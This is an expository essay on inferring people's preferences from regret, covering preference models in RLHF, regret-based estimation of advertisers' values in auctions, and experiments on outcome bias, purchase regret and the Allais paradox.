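Most programs that learn from comparisons still assume partial return, and many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Suppose people judge by regret, but a program models them as adding up rewards. The program fits a number to each action so that the totals predict people's preferences. The numbers that fit are Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the regret with its sign reversed, which researchers call the *optimal advantage*. The program then uses these numbers as rewards, although they measure how much each action loses.

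If the advantages are exact, this mistake doesn't harm the agent's behaviour. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages. The highest total an agent can reach is therefore 0, and it does so only by always taking an action that was already optimal. The agent may even learn faster, because the long-term loss from each action now appears immediately.

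If the estimated numbers along a circular route add up to slightly more than 0, an agent that treats them as rewards will drive around it forever. If every circular route has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even when it would do better to keep going. The alternative is to take the action with the highest number in each state. In 1,080 simulated runs, the two approaches performed differently in only 75, and 73 of those were consistent with this explanation about circular routes.

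Confusing advantage with reward is more serious for an observer who wants to know someone's preferences, because an advantage combines what that person wants with how the world works. Suppose a program learns from the lottery player's judgements that buying a ticket has an advantage of −1. If the shop then offers tickets with a 1/400 chance of winning, someone who cares only about money should buy one, because it is worth 0.50 to her. The stored −1 would still count against buying. A reward function that recorded how she values money would give the right answer for either ticket.

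Knox and colleagues apply the same reading to how language models are trained. In the systems they discuss, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, people compare single replies, and the developers treat the learned score as the reward for a reply. They train the model as if the conversation ended after that reply, although it may continue for many turns. If people judge replies by regret, the score already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so training on one reply at a time makes sense. The calculations are identical in both readings, so the success of these systems doesn't show which one is right.

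*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds regret into the training method. The method scores a reply by how far it falls short of the best one available, on the grounds that people who compare replies implicitly imagine better ones. This seems plausible when the person comparing replies knows what a good answer would look like, but less so when she asked the question because she didn't know.

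Learning a reward function with the regret model also takes a lot of computation, because regret depends on the best policy, which changes whenever the program revises its guess about the rewards. In the delivery study, the program approximated the calculation with 70 ready-made policies. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues derived from the regret model in 2023, avoids the problem by skipping the reward function and looking directly for the policy that makes people's comparisons most likely. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models, and uses contrastive preference learning because it turns the task into ordinary supervised learning.

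This is convenient for anyone who only needs an agent to behave well, but it is worse for inferring preferences, because the program learns a policy and no reward function. The policy is at least supposed to be the one the judge considers best, rather than the one she follows, mistakes included. Someone who wanted to know what to do in a new situation would still have to work out the reward function behind it.

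### Teaching people how to judge

All these methods depend on people judging the way the program assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people judge that way instead of changing the model. They reused the delivery game and taught everyone its rewards beforehand.

In one experiment, people compared segments while seeing either the regret or the partial return of each one. Regret was described to them as the least money that the driver had lost by not taking the best route. Their answers agreed more with whichever number they saw, although nobody told them to use it. An observer who doesn't already know the rewards can't use this method, but the result shows that people's comparisons don't depend only on what they value.

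In another, they trained ten people to compare drives by "score so far" (partial return) and ten by "biggest possible final score", which amounts to regret when both drives start from the same square and outcomes are deterministic. Both groups followed their training. Asked how much they agreed with their rule, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 7 meant "always agreed", the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial return group 4.2. This is some evidence that regret is close to a standard people already accept, which matters if we want to infer their preferences from their judgements.

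When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule in the delivery game and then tested them in a spaceship game with different rewards, partial return training still worked but regret training had no significant effect. People in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations, and the researchers suspect they were tired. The researchers also point out that the untrained group already judged largely by regret, so there was less room for improvement.

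Changing only the question is easier. The researchers asked nine people "Which path do you prefer?", nine "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. The researchers had removed data from 33 of the 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results come from a rather select group of judges.

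Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers might deliberately collect both kinds of judgement. Comparisons of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and comparisons of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Collecting both could help an observer work out whether the lottery player enjoys tickets. Suppose the observer also asks her to compare the result of buying a losing ticket with the result of not buying. If she enjoys tickets, the losing ticket costs her 2 but brings 1.50 of excitement, so she is only 0.50 worse off. If she doesn't enjoy them, she is 2 worse off.

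| Explanation of the purchase | Judges buying the better decision | Prefers losing with a ticket to not buying |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys tickets | 62% | 38% |
| Misjudges the odds | 62% | 12% |
| Buys on impulse | 27% | 12% |

The observer can tell the three explanations apart only by using the answers to both questions. He has to assume that she answers each question as he meant it, with errors of the size in the formula. If the result affects her judgement of the decision, the columns will no longer be independent evidence.

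Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing this in a version of the game that involved chance. They added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, so entering one was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one nearby, wherever the van came out. Ten people answered the neutral question, ten answered the question about decision-making, and ten answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them consider where the van actually ended up. Neither of the last two questions moved people significantly towards the model it was meant to encourage. The question about which path to start with moved them significantly towards full regret, which the researchers had not intended. With so few people and several comparisons, this could easily be a coincidence.

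## Market data: inferring values from how much bidders could have gained

A search engine that auctions advertising space records what each advertiser bids, but has no direct measure of what a click is worth to her. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) estimate that value from her bids by calculating how much more she could have gained by bidding differently.

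Regret in this method is a calculated quantity that doesn't depend on whether any advertiser felt sorry about a bid. Software probably placed many of the bids studied. Other auction research deals with the feeling of regret. *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices* (2017), for example, models bidders who anticipate the regret they may feel after winning or losing.

### Assuming low regret instead of optimal bids

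Economists usually infer bidders' values by assuming an equilibrium, in which each bid is the best response to the others. Nekipelov and colleagues think this assumption is unrealistic for search advertising, because new campaigns start every day and advertisers are still learning how to bid. They assume only that an advertiser's average regret is small.

In these auctions, each advertiser bids an amount per click. The engine ranks the ads by bid and quality score and gives higher-ranked ads better positions. For each click, it charges the advertiser roughly the lowest bid that would have kept her ad's position. If a click is worth v to an advertiser, her chance of getting one in an auction is P, and her average payment per auction is C, then her average gain per auction is vP − C.

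The observer considers every other bid b′ that she could have made throughout, with everyone else bidding as they did. Let ΔP(b′) and ΔC(b′) be the resulting changes in her chance of a click and her payment. Her regret is at most ε if, for every b′,

v × ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε.

This means no fixed bid would have raised her average gain by more than ε. The observer can map every pair (v, ε) that satisfies this condition, without choosing ε in advance. For each ε, the possible values form an interval that widens as ε grows.

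The benchmark here is the best single bid in hindsight, whereas the formula for Reg uses the best possible policy. If the bidder varies her bids cleverly, she can beat every fixed bid, which makes her regret negative. The best fixed bid also depends on what her rivals did, which she may not have been able to predict. So this measure is closer to outcome regret than to decision regret, although averaging over many auctions removes most of the luck in single clicks.

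### Three possible bids

Suppose an advertiser has three possible bids and always uses the middle one.

| Bid | Chance of a click | Average payment per auction | Gain if v = 0.60 | Gain if v = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Used | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Higher | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The higher bid would have raised her chance of a click by 0.2 and her payment by 0.15, which is 0.75 per extra click. If she has no regret, a click is worth at most 0.75 to her. The lower bid would have saved 0.10 and cost her 0.2 of a click, or 0.50 per click, so a click is worth at least 0.50. If we allow regret of up to ε, the range becomes

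0.50 − 5ε ≤ v ≤ 0.75 + 5ε.

With ε = 0.05, v can be anything from 0.25 to 1.00. An advertiser who values a click at 1.00 loses 0.05 per auction by not bidding higher, and one who values it at 0.25 loses 0.05 by not bidding lower. The same bids therefore fit both a careful advertiser with a value of 0.60 and a careless one with a value of 1.00.

This is a milder form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because each possible value requires a specific amount of irrationality. The observer gets that amount by assuming that the advertiser wants only clicks and money, that every click is worth the same to her, and that she is trying to gain rather than lose.

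The range also depends on which alternatives the observer includes. If they include staying out of the auctions, paying nothing and getting no clicks, then the advertiser's regret at a value of 0.25 is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The lower limit on her value for ε = 0.05 then rises to 0.375.

An observer can sometimes prove from the bids that an advertiser made a mistake without learning how much she values a click. Suppose she alternates between the lower and higher bids. Her average chance of a click is still 0.4, but she now pays 0.225 per auction. The middle bid would have bought the same number of clicks for 0.025 less, so her regret is at least 0.025 whatever a click is worth to her. Her regret is exactly 0.025 for every value from 0.50 to 0.75, so the observer still can't tell which of these values is hers.

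### Choosing a single value

An observer who wants a single estimate of an advertiser's value might choose the value that gives the advertiser the least regret. Nekipelov and colleagues do this with relative regret, which is regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have gained, because absolute regret is hard to compare between ads.

This rule picks 0.75, the top of the range, for the advertiser who alternates. If a click is worth 0.625, the best fixed bid would have gained her 0.05 per auction, so her relative regret is 50%. If a click is worth 0.75, the best fixed bid would have gained her 0.10, so her relative regret is 25%. Above 0.75, her relative regret rises again. Her absolute regret is the same throughout the range.

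Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017) point out in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* that relative regret favours larger values, and minimise absolute regret instead. But either rule adds the normative assumption that the advertiser is about as rational as her bids allow. Jalaly and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred regret is a lower bound on her actual regret.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their rule to a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They examined nine accounts in one industry whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour. Each account contained many ads with separate bids. For almost 30% of the ads in an account, regret was practically zero or negative at some value per click. Relative regret for the rest was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value of a click. Bidding below one's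 value can increase an advertiser's profit in this kind of auction, so the low bids weren't necessarily mistakes.

They interpret the higher regrets as a sign that advertisers were still learning. This is plausible, and the bid for one of the ads with higher regret was still rising. However, the method assumes that the value of a click stays fixed, so a change in that value during the week would also look like regret. Nobody knew the advertisers' true values, so these results can't show how accurate the estimates were.

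### Bidders with known values

Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on people whose values they had assigned. They put 120 participants into groups of five and ran 1,500 auctions per group, one every second. They randomly assigned each group member a value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. The five advertising positions had click rates from 2% to 38%, and participants could change their bids at any time.

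Half the groups used the generalised second-price rule, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, which charges each advertiser for the loss her presence causes the others. Under VCG, bidding exactly what a click is worth is the best strategy whatever anyone else does, so a participant who knows her value and wants only coins makes a mistake if she bids anything else. Nisan and Noti told half the participants their values and left the other half to work them out from their earnings.

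The participants never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more often as the game went on. To estimate each person's value, Nisan and Noti calculated that person's regret over the last 750 auctions for every possible value from 1 to 60 and chose the value with the lowest absolute regret. They compared these estimates with those from standard methods that assume equilibrium or best replies.

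| Payment rule | Method | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Least regret | 17.7% | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 17.4% | 23.4% |
| Second-price | Least regret | 18.1% | 25.5% |
| Second-price | Best reply to the others' bids | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| Second-price | Equilibrium with VCG prices | 21.5% | 30.6% |

The errors are percentages of the true value, and the root mean square gives large errors more weight. In the second-price auctions, the least-regret method significantly outperformed only the equilibrium method in the last row. Still, it did at least as well as methods that assume much more about how people bid, and it used the same procedure for both payment rules.

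The averages combine very different results for people with high and low values. People with a value of 45 lost less than 6% of what they could have gained with the best fixed bid, while people with a value of 21 lost more than half. Those with low values had less to gain, so the difference in coins was smaller. But they also bid too high, as if their clicks were worth more. In the VCG auctions, the estimation error was about 40% for the lowest values and 13% for the highest. In the second-price auctions, the least-regret estimate for people with the lowest value averaged 137% of the true value, or about 29 for someone whose value was 21.

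Nisan and Noti suggest that people with low values found it frustrating to keep losing the good positions, and kept trying to win them even though this cost too much. Values were assigned at random, so the difference can't be due to the kind of people who had low ones. How well people pursued a goal in the auctions therefore depended on which goal they had. This complicates Ghosal and colleagues' approach, which measures how rationally someone pursues an assigned goal and then uses that figure to infer their own goals.

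The estimate of 29 may also not be wrong. If a participant enjoys beating the other four, winning a good position is worth more to her than the coins it brings. The researchers knew how many coins they had assigned to a click, but not everything the participants wanted. I think frustration and a wish to win are both likely, but we can't tell from the bids how much each contributed.

If we count the overbidding as a mistake, we can correct for it. For each bidder in the second-price auctions, Nisan and Noti found the position she occupied most often and adjusted the estimate of her value for the average bias at that position. For example, they divided the estimate by 1.37 if she was usually last. This greatly reduced the errors, but they had calculated the correction from the same bidders' true values, which an observer of an ordinary market wouldn't have. They present the improvement as an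 upper limit on what such a correction could achieve.

Nisan and Noti had more success with a method that needs only the bids. It averages all possible values, weighting each by one divided by its regret. If the only candidates were 20, with a regret of 1, and 30, with a regret of 2, the estimate would be (20 × 1 + 30 × ½) / 1.5, or about 23. The method assumes only that people are more likely to act in ways that have lower regret, not that they come as close as possible to zero regret. Nisan and Noti introduced it in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017). They tested it on their auction data and on earlier experiments with simple two-player games, and found it consistently more precise than methods based on equilibrium.

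### Estate agents who ignored advice

Jalaly and colleagues point out that Nisan and Noti paid people to take part, so participants stayed in the game even when frustrated, whereas bidders in a real market can leave. They also suggest that minimising absolute regret would have given better estimates for people with low values, but the current version of Nisan and Noti's paper already uses absolute regret and still overestimates those values.

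Jalaly and colleagues studied estate agents bidding for advertising space on the property website Zillow. Unlike many advertisers on search engines, these agents placed their own bids. Zillow recommended a bid to each agent, meant to buy as many displays of her ad as her budget allowed. At first, agents followed the recommendation in fewer than half of their bid changes, but after more than five months they followed it almost every time.

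In six active markets, Jalaly and colleagues inferred what a display was worth to each agent by finding the value that minimised her regret. They then used that value to calculate how she would have done if she had always bid the recommended amount. About half of the agents who didn't follow the recommendations had more regret than they would have had by following them. Jalaly and colleagues think the agents didn't trust a tool that came from the company selling the space.

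The method picks the value that makes the agents' own bids look best, so their true regret is no lower than estimated. But the recommended bids might not have been better at the agents' true values. An agent who values displays less than the estimate might have been right to reject a bid that would have bought more of them. Most agents also had small budgets, and Jalaly and colleagues warn that bids limited by a budget may contain too little information to identify the bidder's value.

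### What low regret reveals about a learner

All these estimates use the prices of clicks or displays. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer without such prices. Their *learner* chooses repeatedly and finds out how rewarding each choice was. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards. A learner is *no-regret* if her average regret per choice approaches zero over time, so she may make many mistakes at first.

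They give the example of someone who is still discovering what films she likes and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer can predict that her best choice is whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her total regret is at most f(T) after T choices, then someone who followed these predictions would have total regret of at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 covers the first choice, when the observer has nothing to copy. If her best choice depends on the situation, the observer copies what she last did in the same situation, and the limit becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

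Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that low regret guarantees only that the observer can learn the preferred action in each situation. Suppose a viewer chooses among four genres and watches a thriller every night. Her regret is zero if thrillers are worth 1 to her and the others nothing, but it is also zero if all four are worth 0.25. Any values the observer guesses will be wrong by some fixed amount under at least one of these reward functions. That error recurs every night, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of nights. The observer also can't tell how the viewer ranks the other three genres, and so wouldn't know what to recommend if the thrillers ran out.

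In the auction example, zero regret limited the value of a click to between 0.50 and 0.75 because the observer knew what every alternative bid would have cost and assumed that a single unknown number, v, determined how good each bid was. Knowing the best bid therefore limited the possible values of all the others. With more bids to choose from, the range for v could be much narrower. The person watching films, by contrast, has a separate unknown value for each genre, and no prices connect them.

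To learn those values, the observer needs a more specific assumption about how she chooses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner who follows Ghosal and colleagues' choice model, with a fixed rationality level β, while her estimates of the rewards improve over time. The observer counts how often she picks each option and uses the odds to infer the differences in reward, as with Tom's cake.

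Suppose she watches 70 thrillers, 20 comedies and 10 documentaries in 100 nights. If β = 1, thrillers are worth about 1.25 (ln 3.5) more to her than comedies, and comedies are worth about 0.69 more than documentaries. Here too, the observer must already know β. Her early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as the record gets longer.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the learner's own estimates grows no faster than √T, and she keeps choosing every option reasonably often, then the observer's total error grows at most about as fast as √(T log T). Quadrupling the number of choices therefore cuts the limit on the average error nearly in half. The guarantee is weaker if she rarely chooses some options, and it doesn't apply until she has chosen each one at least once.

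With a fixed β, however, this learner doesn't have vanishing regret. Even after she knows exactly what she likes, she still watches comedies and documentaries 30% of the time. In the example with β = 1, her regret averages about 0.45 per night. The observer can work out how much she likes these genres only because she keeps making these mistakes, and makes large ones less often than small ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a realistic model of human limitations, since the learner must eventually estimate the rewards perfectly. Nisan and Noti's low-value bidders were still bidding too high after hundreds of auctions, so an observer who assumed that their most frequent bids were their best ones would have mistaken a persistent error for a higher value.

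## Experiments: what people's regret about their own choices responds to

The auction studies calculated regret without asking how any bidder felt. An observer who relies on expressed regret needs to know whether it depends on the quality of a decision or on its result. The two are rarely separate in everyday life, because bad decisions tend to have bad results. Experimenters can hold one fixed while they vary the other, or ask people to reconsider a decision before it has any result.

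### Good decisions with bad results

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) kept the decision fixed and varied the result. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. If the reward function counts only years of life, operating gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 if he does nothing, so the decision regret of operating is 0 whether he lives or dies.

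Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind this and fourteen similar decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings of the physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the true effect is probably larger.

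Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be fair evidence about a decision. After a death, someone who doesn't know what the physician knew may reasonably suspect that the risk was higher than it looked. Baron and Hershey therefore told the students everything the physician knew. A person looking back on her own choice is in much the same position as those students, as long as she remembers the choice accurately. She may learn something from the result about the odds next time, but not about what she knew when she chose.

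In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. For example, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he will learn the gamble's outcome either way.

| His choice | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Sure $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Sure $200 | The gamble would have won nothing | 15.1 |

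The man who takes the sure sum has $200 in both of the last two rows, so only outcome regret can make their ratings differ. Weighted by the odds, the ratings average 4.7 for the gamble and 10.5 for the sure sum. These raters thought the sure sum was the better decision by about 6 points, but luck alone moved their rating of the gamble by 14 points. So an observer who hears from a single gambler would mostly learn whether he won.

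The bias also affected whom people trusted. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate draws from a deck whose mix of colours is unknown, then switches to an ordinary deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck is a poor one, but less sense after a red card. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When she lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

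Most of the people Baron and Hershey asked said that results shouldn't count (seven out of eight in the first experiment), but showed the bias anyway. Others defended counting the result, including one who wrote that success "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a death. The outcome's effect was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when his physician had. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports a failure to reproduce a related finding,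 that chance results affect how ethical people think a decision was.

But the people in Aiyer and colleagues' study didn't share the students' principles. Asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they averaged more than 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations. Some of the others may have thought the question was about the risks a surgeon ought to weigh. If they did mean that the outcome should count, then judging by results is part of their standard for a good decision, and an observer can't treat it as a mistake they would correct.

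A good result also made people think that more patients would have chosen the operation (4.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.78 after a death). In an exploratory analysis, Aiyer and colleagues estimated that this accounted for only about 15% of the bias. But self-blame depends partly on whether a choice seems normal, so a bad result that makes a choice seem less normal can produce self-blame for a decision that was fine.

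All these people were judging somebody else's decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that they didn't test how people judge their own, but they cite experiments from the 1970s in which unforeseeable consequences changed how much people said they had enjoyed a task they had agreed to do. Outcomes probably also affect how people judge their own decisions when the loss is theirs.

People may even anticipate the bias. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2020) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Someone who cares only about succeeding would value a rise from 10% to 20% as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. But at the low end she will probably fail anyway, and then her effort will look wasted. Lewis and Simmons suggest that such a bias explains the pattern. If so, an observer who judges how much people want something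 by how hard they work for it will underestimate their desire for things they probably won't get.

### The same bad result, with better and worse reasons

Inman and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Repeat Purchase versus Switching Decisions*, varied the reasons for a choice while keeping its result bad. They asked business students to imagine buying something, such as a flight or a backpack, and then either buying the same brand again or switching to another. The second purchase was always a disappointment. The students rated their regret with three questions on a 10-point scale.

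| What the student knew when choosing | Regret after staying | Regret after switching |
|---|---|---|
| *240 students* | | |
| Nothing about the earlier purchase | 6.56 | 7.50 |
| The earlier purchase went well | 6.77 | 7.56 |
| The earlier purchase went badly | 8.09 | 5.80 |
| *406 other students* | | |
| It went badly, after little use of the brand | 8.45 | 6.30 |
| It went badly, after long use of the brand | 7.98 | 7.03 |
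| *92 other students* | | |
| A strong reason for the choice | 7.22 | 7.33 |
| A weak reason for the choice | 7.40 | 8.73 |

Without a reason to switch, the students expected to regret switching more than staying, by about half a standard deviation. After a bad experience, they expected to regret staying more than switching, by about two standard deviations. Regret was about one standard deviation higher when the reason for switching was weak than when it was strong.

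One bad flight is weaker evidence against an airline that someone has used happily for years than against one she has used only a few times, so a careful person would have less reason to switch after the long history. The students' regret followed the same pattern in the rows on brand history, where the difference between staying and switching was 2.15 after a short history and 0.95 after a long one. This is what we would expect if regret responded to how good the choice was given what the chooser knew.

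It also agreed with what students thought they would do. Inman and Zeelenberg gave 71 other students the same stories without the ending and asked them to choose. 80% stayed with the brand after a good experience, and 7% did after a bad one. The first group's highest regret was therefore for staying after a bad experience, which hardly anyone would have chosen to do.

Outcome regret would also produce this pattern, without any self-blame. The result was the same in every story, but students could believe different things about the rejected option. Someone who returns to a bad airline and has another bad flight can easily imagine that a different airline would have been better. Someone who switches and has a bad flight knows that her old airline was bad too, so she has less reason to think she missed out. Two of the three questions make this explanation more likely, because they asked whether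 students would change the decision if they could do it over and how much happier a different decision would have made them.

The last group provides a better test, because the researchers stated the reasons directly. A student switched deodorants either because the formula of her old one had changed and she had compared the active ingredients (a strong reason), or because she liked the shape of the package (a weak one). But some of the strong reasons also described real advantages. If the new backpack was more durable, the old one would have been worse in that respect. And when students stayed with the same brand, the quality of the reason made almost no difference to regret (7.22 with a strong reason, 7.40 with a weak one). People seem to hold themselves responsible for the quality of their reasons mainly when they have done something unusual. An observer who relies on regret to identify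 bad decisions will therefore miss many that consist of carrying on as before.

Inman and Zeelenberg also asked this group how justifiable the decision was. Weaker reasons made it seem less justifiable, and students who found it less justifiable reported more regret. Controlling for these ratings reduced the estimated effect of the reason on regret from −0.33 to −0.16, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that justification explains most of the effect. But the students rated the decision after reading how badly it had turned out, and Baron and Hershey's results suggest that this alone makes a decision look worse. Some of the correlation between justifiability and regret may come from people who felt regret and then judged their reasons more harshly.

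Students predicted regret even when they had good reasons for their choice. The lowest average in the table is 5.80, from students who imagined having good reasons to switch and being unlucky. This fits Connolly and Zeelenberg's theory, which treats the comparison of outcomes and self-blame as separate components of regret. However, no student imagined a purchase that went well, so the study can't show how much of the regret came from the result. The students were also predicting their feelings about an imaginary backpack.

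People can judge a decision against their own plans as well as against general standards of good reasoning. In *On bad decisions and deciding badly*, Pieters and Zeelenberg (2005) examined regret about departing from one's intentions. In *Regret*, Seta, Seta and colleagues found in four experiments that decisions were less regrettable when they were consistent with the decision-maker's goals, mood or personality. In the first experiment, decisions were less regrettable when they served the goal of changing one's typical behaviour.

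If the lottery player had resolved that morning not to buy a ticket, regret at breaking the resolution would support the explanation that she bought it on impulse. But if she had resolved to spend her savings on tickets and then lost her nerve, she might be annoyed with herself for being weak, even though not buying them was the better choice under a reward function that counts only money. As with White's ambitious man, her regret doesn't show whether the resolution or the action expresses what she wants.

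### Taking a choice back before the result comes in

The simplest way to keep results from distorting people's judgements is to ask for them before the results are known. Suppose the shopkeeper offers the lottery player her 2 back before the draw. If she cares only about money and bought on impulse, she should accept once the impulse has passed, because the ticket is worth 1. If she enjoys tickets, or thinks the odds are better than they are, she values the ticket at 2.50 and should keep it. Telling her the true odds and asking again would show whether she had misjudged them.

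This works only if people give up an object when they no longer want it. Baron and Hershey mention a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves. Refusing a refund may therefore reflect attachment to the ticket, or fear that it will win for somebody else.

Economists have mostly studied retractions of a different kind of choice. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice includes a rule called the *sure-thing principle*, to choose between some hypothetical gambles. Savage's answers broke this rule, but after thinking about them he changed them and decided that he had corrected an error.

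The following version uses invented sums. A single draw from 100 numbered tickets determines what each option pays.

| | Tickets 1–5 | Tickets 6–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe option | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Problem 1, risky option | $0 | $300 | $200 |
| Problem 2, safe option | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Problem 2, risky option | $0 | $300 | $0 |

In each problem, tickets 26–100 pay the same whichever option one takes. The sure-thing principle says that these tickets should therefore make no difference, and the rest of the table is the same in both problems. In expected utility theory, if u is the value of a sum of money, the safe option is better by

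0.25 u(200) − 0.20 u(300) − 0.05 u(0)

in both problems, so a person should choose safe twice or risky twice. Choosing safe in the first problem and risky in the second is the Allais paradox. Allais thought this choice was reasonable. Only in the first problem does the safe option guarantee a prize, and many people care about that.

Savage's change of mind doesn't prove that everyone who breaks the principle has made a mistake. In 1952, he and Milton Friedman argued that such axioms are so appealing that nobody would deliberately violate them. Chris Starmer objected in 2005 that they were predicting behaviour from a judgement about what is reasonable, and that this step needs evidence.

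In the 1974 study mentioned earlier, Slovic and Tversky tried to observe the judgement directly. They gave 29 people hypothetical problems of this sort, then gave each person an argument for the pattern they hadn't chosen. When people chose again, the most common pattern still broke the sure-thing principle.

A later experiment at the University of Osnabrück tested 147 people, who could win money depending on their choices. At first, 87 obeyed the principle and 60 broke it. Those who had broken it then read an argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for choosing the safe option first and then the risky one. Everyone then chose again.

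| First choices | Argument shown | Obeyed afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the principle (87) | For the Allais pattern | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the principle (60) | For obeying the principle | 32 | 28 |

About as many people switched to the principle as switched away from it, so 61 people violated it after reading the arguments, compared with 60 before. At first, the violations were divided fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its opposite (risky, then safe). Afterwards, 50 people chose the Allais pattern and 11 chose the opposite. The opposite pattern looks like a mistake by most people's own standards, since many gave it up and nobody was offered a reason to adopt it. The Allais pattern is harder to dismiss as a mistake, because 31 people adopted it after thinking about it and only 16 abandoned it in favour of the principle.

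In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had participants read abstract statements of several axioms and report, with money at stake, which ones they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a participant's choices conflicted with an axiom she had selected, the researchers showed her the conflict and let her change her choices, give up the axiom or keep both.

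Eighty-three percent of participants wanted their choices to obey the sure-thing principle, but 75% of those then broke it, so about 62% of all participants contradicted themselves. Of these, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the principle and 50% did neither.

People who resolved the conflict thus preferred the axiom to their choices by about two to one. This supports Savage, but the largest group left the contradiction alone. In the working paper *When Choices are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded that most of the axiom violations in their sample were mistakes. The abstract of the published version refers more cautiously to "many individuals" who revise their choices to be consistent with the axioms, which is a better description of the results for the sure-thing principle.

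### From "took it back" to "it was a mistake"

In the Osnabrück experiment, 32 people retracted choices that broke the sure-thing principle, and 33 retracted choices that obeyed it. If people want different things, all of them could have been correcting mistakes. But some may have just gone along with whatever argument they had last read.

The experimenters argue convincingly that people weren't only obeying the experimenter. If they had been, people would have been equally likely to accept either argument. Yet 53% of those who read the argument for the principle switched to following it, while 36% of those who read Allais's argument adopted his pattern, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Payment also gave people a reason to choose what they wanted. These results don't show how many of the switches were due to pressure.

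We can get a rough idea by taking Savage's side. Suppose that obeying the principle is never a mistake. Then the 33 people out of 87 who stopped obeying it took back sound choices, which is a rate of 38%. Now suppose that people take back a real mistake 90% of the time, and that people whose choices were sound are as easily moved by one argument as by the other. If m is the share of mistakes among the 60 people who broke the principle, then

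0.90m + 0.38(1 − m) = 0.53,

so m is about 0.3. The probability that a choice was a mistake, given that someone took it back, is then 0.90 × 0.3 / 0.53, or about one half. An observer who treated each of these retractions as a correction would be wrong about as often as right. The 90% is a guess, and Allais's defenders would reject the first assumption, but some calculation like this is necessary.

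Nielsen and Rehbeck's design reduces one kind of pressure, because nobody argues with the participant and she sees only that two of her own decisions conflict. She may still want to look consistent, and changing a couple of lottery choices might be less embarrassing than rejecting a principle she had just endorsed. But half of those with a conflict over the sure-thing principle left the conflict unresolved, which is hard to explain if most people were anxious to please the experimenter or appear consistent. Some of those who left it may not have cared, or may not have understood what was wrong.

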